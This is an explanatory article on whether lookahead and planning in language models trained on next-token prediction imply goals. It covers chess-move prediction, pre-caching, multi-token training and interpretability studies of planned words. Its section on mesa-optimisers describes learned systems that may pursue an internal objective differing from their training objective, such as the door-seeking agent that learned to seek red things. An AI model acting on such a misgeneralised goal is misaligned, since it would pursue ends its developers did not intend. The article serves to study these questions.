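# Whether planning in service of next-token prediction amounts to goal-directedness

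## Next-token prediction, planning and goals

A large language model is a neural network trained to estimate what is likely to come next in a text. Some of the computation behind that estimate concerns words well beyond the next one. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this forward-looking computation amounts to having goals, or could easily turn into it.

Suppose a program's only task is to predict the next move in the record of a chess game. White is a strong club player whose knight can move to a square where it attacks Black's king and queen at once, a tactic called a fork. Black would have to deal with the attack on the king, and White would then take the queen. A player who chose the knight move almost certainly foresaw this, so the program should predict better if it also works out Black's reply and the capture that follows.

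In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how much search improves predictions of human chess moves. They started with Maia, a family of networks that other researchers had trained on human games, using about 10 million for each band of playing strength. Maia picks a move directly from the position. They added Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out sequences of moves and replies (50 per position here) and favours first moves that turn out well. The table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted correctly. Ratings are Elo, where higher means stronger.

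| Players' rating | Maia alone | With search, best setting | With search, heaviest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

The gains are small but grow with the player's strength, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more deeply. The last column shows that a search that gives too much weight to winning predicts people's moves less accurately than no search at all.

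Here the experimenters added the search from outside the network. It is harder to tell from scores whether a network learns something similar by itself. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model named Allie on game records, much as a language model is trained on text. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves alone and 55.9% with added search. The largest version of Maia-3, described by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) in *Chessformer*, matched 57.1% on the same test positions with no search step and less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Maia-3 may have learned in training to do what the search used to do, or it may just recognise patterns better, and the score would be the same either way.

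Suppose, though, that a network does compute the line that wins the queen. White wanted to win and the engineers wanted accurate predictions, but it is harder to say what goal of the network's own the calculation serves, if any. If the record listed White as a beginner, a good predictor would assign blunders a higher probability, and one entry later it has to predict a move by Black, who wants the opposite result.

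### How a next-token predictor works

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the chess model Allie, each possible move is a token, 1,968 in all. General language models instead read game records as ordinary text. In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini played a few dozen games against such a model by giving it the moves so far and asking for the next one. It played very well even in positions that had never appeared online, so it can't have been just repeating memorized games.

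Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

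Training compares the probabilities with what the text actually contains. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The next-token loss is the average of this penalty over the training text:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower $L$. If White plays the knight fork, the penalty is 1.61 (in natural logarithms) if the model gave that move a probability of 0.2, and 0.51 if it gave it 0.6. Training rewards the model for working out Black's reply only through this reduction in the penalty.

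The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often players choose each move, regardless of which move is best. Suppose 60% of players at White's level find the fork, and count all the other moves as one outcome. A model that gives the fork a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of about 0.67 nats. A model that gives it 0.99 because it is the best move has an average loss of about 1.85.

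Although each prediction covers one token, the predictions together determine a probability for every possible text. This is the chain rule of probability:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If the fork has probability 0.6, Black's king move 0.8 after that, and the capture 0.95 after both, the three-move sequence has probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.46. The fork's 0.6 must also equal the combined probability of all the continuations that begin with it. A correct one-token prediction therefore reflects how the text is likely to continue, but the network doesn't have to work out any of those continuations and could reach 0.6 by recognising a familiar pattern.

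During training, the model always predicts from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses. This method is called teacher forcing, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces it to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. If the model puts most of its probability on a quiet rook move but the record contains the fork, the model is penalized and makes its next prediction from the record, so its guess has no effect on the text that follows. When the finished model generates text, its choices do become part of the text, a discrepancy that Noci, Bachmann and colleagues note in *Thinking into the Future* (2026). They also argue that a training signal reaching only one step ahead, together with having to commit to a token at every step, may lead a model into dead ends.

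Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and passes these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. One processes each position separately, and the other, attention, lets a position take in information from other positions. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe attention as moving information from one token's stream into another's. In a language model, a mask blocks attention to later positions, since otherwise the network could read the next token instead of predicting it.

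Later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones. If the network computes at White's move that Black's queen is about to be captured, that result is still available when it predicts Black's reply. Teacher forcing keeps the model's guesses out of later predictions, but it doesn't block access to these internal results. Training can therefore favour pre-caching, which means computing something at one position because it lowers the loss at later ones, even if it doesn't help predict the next token.

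One experiment counts against reading more layers of processing as more steps of foresight. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) used an eight-layer Maia-3, which reads the board square by square instead of a written record and takes the player's rating as an input. Litman switched off its attention units one at a time and measured the change in a given move's score to find the depth of the computation behind that move. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500, with every weight fixed, made the average depth for knight forks 0.88 of a layer deeper. But the computation for outright blunders also shifted deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer. Checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by amounts that Litman could not tell apart, so the number of moves to foresee did not predict the size of the shift.

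A model that has had only this kind of training is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train it further. In instruction tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, they continue the training on instructions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a score for each whole answer is used to adjust the weights, so training can reinforce an early token for what it led to. This incentive differs from that of the next-token loss. An argument based only on that loss applies directly to base models, but it needs further steps to cover the chatbots that most people use.

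### Planning, goals and the two positions

Planning means working out where different possible steps would lead and using the result to choose the present step. Lookahead is broader and includes any internal computation that carries information about tokens later than the next one. A chess network that has learned to associate a certain arrangement of pieces with losing the queen has lookahead, but it hasn't planned if it hasn't compared alternatives.

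An instrumental goal is pursued only because it helps to achieve something else, while a terminal goal is pursued for its own sake. For a chess player who wants to capture the opponent's queen in order to win, the capture is an instrumental goal. Winning may be a terminal goal, or the player may want to win only to raise a rating or collect on a bet.

One position in the dispute is that a language model looks ahead only because doing so lowers the next-token loss, and that its lookahead therefore implies no further goals. The other is that machinery able to search for plans can be pointed at other objectives, whatever training produced it for. (Researchers speak of retargetable search when a process accepts any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for the one given.)

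Some people do not fit neatly into either camp. In a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, habryka and dxu discuss a model that could develop planning and instrumental goals purely to predict the next token. They then consider the possibility that the same machinery "probably can be repurposed pretty easily" to complete a whole task. habryka guesses that a lot of it would transfer, but admits that the argument is hard to make explicit. It matters a lot for safety whether next-token training makes a model myopic, meaning indifferent to later consequences.

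### Where the dispute came from

The vocabulary of the second position comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which separates what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in, though nothing inside the cap searches for ways to do so. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

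Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches for weights that lower the loss. The network it finds is sometimes an optimiser too, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Its internal objective is one that worked in training, and may differ from the loss. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour won't show which until a maze has blue doors.

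Why would training produce a searcher at all? They offer a toy model. Suppose a task has $N$ different situations, each needing its own solution. Training has a total effort $P$ to spend, and building a network that can do an amount $x$ of searching for itself costs $f(x)$ of it. The rest of the effort has to spread over all the situations, while the network's own search applies in full to whichever one it meets. Training then does best with the $x$ that maximises

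$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If each extra unit of search takes more of $P$ than the last, the best $x$ is where the next unit would take $N$, so more varied tasks favour more search, as long as $P$ is large enough. Human text is about as varied as a task can be. However, Hubinger and colleagues note that limits on running time favour ready-made rules of thumb, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to process each token.

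They also proposed a route to optimisation that is directly relevant to language models. People often act as optimisers, so a system that predicts people may need to reason about optimisation, and it could probably reuse that machinery to act as an optimiser itself. They did not test this hypothesis experimentally, and their paper is mostly about reinforcement learning.

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, started from language models instead. Its central idea was that the predictor is distinct from the characters whose text it predicts. One network can continue the lines of both a detective and a murderer in a novel, even though their plans conflict. janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which have no goals but govern people who do. In the chess record, the simulated characters White and Black each want to win, but it doesn't follow that the network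 wants either of them to win. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to chatbots in Astral Codex Ten, suggesting that ChatGPT's further training had settled the simulator on a single character, a helpful assistant, rather than replacing it with an agent.

However, some calculations that help predict a text can't be attributed to any character in it. For example, a page may give a large number followed by its two prime factors. The author started with the factors and multiplied them, but a predictor working from left to right reaches the product first. To predict the next tokens well, it would have to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying and which nobody in the text did. If a network learned to search for factors, that search would belong to the predictor, not to a character.

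## How next-token training produces computation for later tokens

Training can adjust what a network computes at earlier tokens to improve its predictions of later ones. For example, an error in predicting one move of a chess record can change what the network computes several moves earlier.

### How a later penalty reaches an earlier position

Suppose the record of a chess game lists a knight fork, then a king move, then the knight taking the queen. At the fork's token position, where the network predicts the king move, one of its layers might also encode that the knight attacks the queen. Attention can carry this information to the king move's token position and raise the predicted probability of the capture there.

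Training then works backwards from the penalties to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would have altered the penalties. From the capture's penalty, the calculation goes back through the layers at the king-move position, through attention to the vector at the fork position, and on to the weights that produced that vector. If a stronger mark would have lowered the capture's penalty, training changes those weights to make the mark stronger, even if the mark doesn't help predict the king move.

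Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the expected penalty for the prediction made at position $j$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ fit the computation at a position to the prediction made there. The terms with $j > i$ fit it to later predictions, which encourages pre-caching. Because training lowers the sum, it favors a change that raises the penalty at one position by 0.05 if the same change lowers a later penalty by 0.2. Next-token training is therefore not greedy about internal computation, even though teacher forcing stops the network's predictions from affecting the text.

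### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

Researchers had already found that a simple readout of a language model's vector at one position can predict, to some extent, tokens beyond the next one. Pre-caching was one possible explanation. Wu and colleagues' alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. A feature indicating that a page is about chess, for instance, can help predict both the next word and the hundredth.

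To tell pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained models with the $j > i$ terms removed, a method called gradient-blocked training. Later positions can still read whatever the network computed earlier, but their losses cannot change how the network learns to compute it. If such a model predicts nearly as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough. The difference between the two losses measures how much pre-caching improves prediction for that kind of network and text.

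Formally, gradient-blocked training looks for weights $\tilde\theta$ that are already the best choice for the present position when every earlier position also uses $\tilde\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the method finds such weights, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of real language models.

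They first built a task that a small network can hardly do without pre-caching. At each position $n$ the network reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It must output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer is a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this easily if its first layer computes the sine of each number as it arrives and its second layer adds up ten stored sines. But the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, so gradient-blocked training does not train the network to store it.

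Ordinary training found the stored-sine solution. With $p = 0.3$, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 when gradients were blocked. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. With $p = 0.01$, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary network still computed it. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 when gradients were blocked.

The difference was much smaller for language. GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, was trained from scratch on web passages cut to 64 tokens. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 and the gradient-blocked version 3.40. A third version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33, so the gradient-blocked model kept about 94% of the benefit of having a context. It did better than the ordinary model on the first few tokens, where it had little past to draw on and could use all its computation for the next token,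 but it did worse on later ones.

A small gap shows that a model could manage without pre-caching, but not how much pre-caching an ordinary model does. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another network that took its information about earlier tokens from the trained ordinary model and was optimized only for the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss on the current prediction by only about 0.02.

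The researchers continued training the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, with and without the block. From 70 million weights upwards, the difference in loss grew with each larger model, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. However, all these models had started from ordinary training, so the experiment partly measures how well a model performs when training stops maintaining features it already relies on. The trend can't support a numerical estimate for today's far larger models, but it suggests that they do more pre-caching.

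The effect is larger in arithmetic than in prose. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, a GPT-2 trained only on multiplication got 99% exactly right with ordinary training and 26% with gradients blocked. The researchers also tested numbers of at most five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. The longer padding raised accuracy with ordinary training, but with gradients blocked it lowered accuracy on the hardest products from 39% to 5%. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so training only for the next token doesn't reward using that position for anything else.

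### Where a particular feature comes from

Gradient blocking measures what a whole model loses, whereas Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace individual features in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They add a source of lookahead that neither hypothesis covers, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training installs a computation because it helps at one position, the network will also carry it out at positions where it doesn't help.

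Take the vector at one position $i$ and one layer, and let $L_j$ be the penalty for the prediction made at position $j$. Let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same penalty with that vector treated as a fixed quantity, so that no gradient passes back through it ("sg" is for stop-gradient). The total gradient then splits exactly:

$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta L_i - \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla_\theta L_j - \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)$$

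$$\text{shared} = \sum_{j}\nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

Each subtraction leaves only the part of the signal that passes through the chosen vector. In the direct part, that signal comes from the prediction made at the vector's position, and in the pre-cached part, it comes from predictions at later positions. The shared part never passes through the vector but still changes it by changing the weights that all positions share.

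One of their toy tasks, Conditioned Majority, isolates pre-caching. The network reads ten random letters, each A, B or C, and then must output the letter that most often came right after an A. For A C B A C C A B B C, the answer is C, which follows an A twice, while B does so once. A two-layer solution first marks every letter that follows an A, then counts the marked letters when the answer is due. The marks don't improve prediction while the random letters are still arriving, because random letters can't be predicted. Ordinary networks got the first answer letter right at least 99% of the time, while gradient-blocked networks did so 76% of the time. Gradient-blocked networks still solved a simpler task, finding the most frequent letter overall, which needs no marks.

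Rofin and colleagues then studied OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far. At any point in a game, some squares could change colour without affecting which moves are legal next, so a network that computed only what it needed for the next move could ignore them. To find out how the network learned to represent each square, they trained it, found the direction in its vectors that encodes the square, then repeated the training and measured at each step how far each part of the gradient pushed the network towards that encoding. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, where positive values mean a push towards the final encoding.

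| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network did learn the irrelevant squares, though less accurately than the relevant ones. The direct training pressure to learn them was indistinguishable from zero, and most of the remaining pressure seems to have come from circuit sharing. These measurements covered only the 16 central squares in a single training run, and the results for individual squares were noisy. The games consisted of random legal moves that no player had planned, so this pre-caching cannot be an imitation of a player's foresight.

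Rofin and colleagues found that blocking gradients raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 in very small language models trained on simple children's stories, while Wu and colleagues found an increase of only 0.12 in GPT-2. On a geometric average, blocking gradients lowered the probability given to the actual next token by more than half in the story models and by about 11% in GPT-2. The two studies used different models and texts, and they also blocked gradients at different points. Wu and colleagues let losses on later tokens keep training the weights that prepare an earlier result for attention to read, while Rofin and colleagues describe a stricter block that cuts the gradient after that step. This may explain part of why the loss rose more in the story models.

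Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as easy to decode from the gradient-blocked models as from the ordinary ones. The feature for how far into the story a passage came did depend on pre-caching. The models had to infer this position because they saw only 64-token extracts. In the middle layers, the pre-cached gradient contributed more to this feature than the direct gradient did.

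### What the Gemma result rules out

Retraining a large model to trace its features would cost too much, so for Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights in the version they used, Rofin and colleagues worked with the finished network. They took about 14,500 features that a separate tool had extracted from one layer. For each feature they found a text where it was active at some position $i$, deleted it there, and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each token $j$ that followed. Their index of pre-caching is the delayed effect divided by the immediate one:

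$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Features with very high or very low values tended to concern computer code and the formal structure of text. This makes sense if code often requires the model to store something, such as an open bracket, until much later.

Next they trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from the same layer, and checked which features the map relied on. If pre-caching were the source of lookahead, the map should have relied most on features with a high $Q$. Instead, reliance on a feature correlated negatively with its $Q$ at every distance they tested. The features most useful for predicting later tokens tended to be ones that mainly affect the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence" for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead in language models does not come from implicit planning.

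The first half of that conclusion fits the data better than the second. A plan can be a breadcrumb. In the chess record, working out that the fork wins the queen helps predict the fork, because a strong player chooses it for that reason. A feature carrying that calculation would strongly affect the next move, get a low $Q$ and count as direct. The same is true of a rhyme picked in advance that shapes the very next word. Whether a feature is a breadcrumb or pre-caching depends on which penalty trained it, and this doesn't settle whether the feature takes part in planning.

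Conversely, a pre-cached feature need not carry information about a later token. The marks in Conditioned Majority record something about the past and are stored for later use. It would not be surprising if a linear map that predicts upcoming words did not use such features.

The index $Q$ also describes only the finished model, so it can't recover which penalties shaped a feature early in training. The linear map covered only a few tokens ahead and would miss information that isn't encoded linearly. A correlation over thousands of features could be negative even if a few pre-cached features did real planning on unusual texts. Still, the test makes it unlikely that most lookahead on ordinary text in a model like Gemma 2 consists of information computed only for later tokens.

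### When teacher forcing prevents planning

Next-token training does not always teach planning where planning would lower the loss, even if later penalties can train earlier computation. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) constructed a task where it does not.

The network receives the links of a small graph in random order. Several separate paths lead from a start node, and the network has to output the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the paths are 3→8→1→6 and 3→5→9→2, and the goal is 2. The answer is 3, 5, 9, 2. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, since only 9 leads to 2 and only 5 leads to 9.

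Under teacher forcing, however, the network predicts each node from the correct preceding nodes. After 5, it can look up the only link that starts from 5 and output 9 without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. The cheat works for every node except the first one after the start, where the network must choose between several links.

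They argue that this node then becomes very hard to learn. Finding it takes a chain of backward steps, and the other nodes in the answer could have provided a training signal for each step. But the network soon uses the cheat to predict those nodes almost perfectly, so their penalties provide hardly any signal. Later penalties can still adjust earlier computations, but the only useful one left is the penalty on a single node, which improves only if the whole chain is right. With 10 candidate operations for each of 5 steps, the network would have to find one combination in 100,000.

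The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, which has several hundred million weights, produced the whole path correctly. For the third column, the researchers replaced the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens during training so that the network could not rely on it. For the last column, they had the network produce the path in reverse, which makes each step a simple lookup.

| Graph | Ordinary training | Answer hidden | Answer reversed |
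|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

After ordinary training, the network did no better than choosing a path at random, even though the test graphs had the same shape as the 200,000 training examples. When the researchers started the answer with a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node, the network followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When they hid the answer during training, GPT-2 Large learned the task on short paths. It learned the last nodes first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. On the longest paths, it couldn't learn the task at all.

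It is much less clear how far this applies to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to explain a plot twist from the clues already on the page without learning to plant the clues, but they did not test this. In an FAQ about the paper, Nagarajan agrees that the striking failure requires paths that do not branch, a condition language does not meet. He also expects a network to succeed if the training data mix easier and harder graphs, because it would learn from short paths the single backward step that it must repeat on longer ones.

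Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, showed that networks can learn even the original task with teacher forcing if the set-up changes. *Excessive Supervision and Shortcuts Prevent In-Domain Learning of Trivial Graph Search*, a later paper, attributes the difficulty to too much supervision of the wrong kind and to the task being so minimal that the network can't break it into smaller parts. So the failure is real but depends on a shortcut that absorbs nearly all the training signal. Prose offers many shortcuts, but few that make everything after the first word predictable.

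### Training on more than the next token

A more direct way to encourage lookahead is to change the objective. In multi-token prediction, a network has several output units, and at each position unit $m$ predicts the token $m$ places ahead. With $k$ units the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p^{(m)}_\theta(x_{i+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary next-token loss. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks this way and then let them generate text one token at a time, using only the first unit. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the networks to predict one extra token raised it to 100%.

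They also tried a tree that branches at every step, where the cheat fails because each node has more than one possible next node. Networks trained on next-token prediction now began to learn the task, and they improved with more data and larger size. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, so removing the cheat is not its only benefit. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token training. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

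Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network on paths of three nodes to explain the benefit. The extra unit has to output the goal using only what it reads from the first layer, so training it teaches that layer to attend to the goal even before the second layer is useful. The second layer then only has to find the node that links to the goal. Under next-token training, the two layers have to learn their roles together. An ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on larger graphs showed the same backward pattern of attention.

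*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that training a network to predict one extra token failed on somewhat longer paths, and that even four extra tokens were not enough on the longest graphs tested. The paper instead trains the network to predict a summary of the later text. The simplest summary lists which tokens will appear, regardless of order, and predicting it solved both of the paper's path tasks perfectly. A more refined summary is the internal vector that a second language model, trained to read text from right to left, produces for the rest of the text.

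They tested the refined version on models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. In the mathematics and coding tests, a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

| Test | Next token only | One extra token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
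| Coding (MBPP) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

These gains are small compared with the jump from chance to perfect accuracy on the graphs, and next-token training still did best on school mathematics. Training the second model also roughly doubles the computation, and Mahajan and colleagues did not give the other methods extra computation to match. If next-token training left large models unable to plan, we would expect an objective designed to fix this to produce a bigger improvement.

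In a 2026 invited talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan called standard next-token generation "fundamentally myopic", citing small tasks on which next-token learning fails to plan and multi-token methods succeed. Myopia here means a failure to learn foresight, which is a weakness in capability. This differs from indifference to later consequences, and a network could have either without the other.

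Large models including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 already use multi-token prediction. Their training directly rewards information about later tokens, so we can't conclude that their lookahead arose only because it improved the next prediction. But the later tokens still come from a fixed text that the network can't change, so it can lower the penalty on its extra outputs only by predicting those tokens better.

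## Plans found inside language models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that finding a future token in a language model's internal vectors does not show that the model planned it. They use a sequence like 0, 2, 4, 6 to make the argument. If a program prints this sequence by adding two each time, anyone who finds a 4 in its memory can tell that it will print 10 three steps later, even though the program has no plan to reach 10.

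Researchers usually look for later tokens with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the vectors. Suppose a probe at the knight fork in a chess record predicts the capture of the queen. The network may have worked out the exchange. It may also have stored only that the knight attacks the queen, in which case the probe adds the capture because it was trained on many games. *Before the Choice* (2026) draws similar distinctions and notes that several of these mechanisms can operate together.

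Hanna and Ameisen tested whether information that a probe can detect in a model's vectors also affects what the model writes. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. From the vectors at the end of the request, a probe could often predict which of four animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the vectors at that position with those from a request that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model. This doesn't prove that the vectors had no effect, because the model could still use the rest of the original request to arrive at the same animal again. But the sentences were ones like "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", which would suit many animals, so there was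 little need to choose one in advance.

The same doubt applies to probes for events further ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models of 24 to 32 billion weights write 500 stories each. They labelled each main event by whether the change was within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. For the next event, they also clearly beat classifiers that saw only the text of the story so far. For later events they did not clearly beat them, so there the probes may be picking up what any attentive reader could guess.

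They also pushed the models' vectors along a probe's direction for social events. In OLMo, strong pushes raised or lowered the share of social events as intended, but made the stories somewhat worse. They found no comparable control in Gemma, even though the probes had worked best on that model.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes by compressing groups of vectors into short codes. They then measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one code $a$ reduces uncertainty about another code $b$:

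$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

On tasks that depend on local grammar, the vectors before the output mostly shared information with the next token. On path-finding tasks, the information reached further ahead and included correct routes that the model did not take. Training on several future tokens at once extended this reach only modestly. But mutual information measures association, so even a program that counts up in twos from a random start would score highly.

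### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. After reading $n$ tokens, the model must have an internal representation of some later token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output words before $t$ that make $t$ fit.

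The main example is the incomplete sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose the article before it writes the noun that the article depends on. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write both "an" and "accountant", that representation meets both conditions.

By contrast, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation probably doesn't influence that choice, and there is no backward planning.

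The definition is strict about causes, but neither condition requires the model to compare alternatives. A model meets the definition if it selects a single word early and then writes towards it.

### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write the line without planning ahead and to choose a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end.

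The researchers trained a separate network to break the model's vectors down into features, each active for a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened which others. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line and promoted the word "like" through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

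The researchers also inserted words that the model had not chosen. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Sometimes the whole line fit the inserted word, as when the model followed a first line about moonlight with "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." In a poem about a chatbot, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but does little to prepare for "green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any token other than the line break.

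The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may miss some features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

### "An accountant" in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, a family of open models, testing versions with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Every model gave "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights did progressively better, but only the one with 14 billion weights gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

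In a similar test, models had to continue text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" or "are". The small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number when the researchers supplied the verb, but they failed to use the answer one word earlier, when choosing the verb.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They strengthened features that promote "an" and features that promote "accountant" itself. Setting such planning features to zero where the model had been right lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five where a model had been wrong raised it sharply. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models chose by default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

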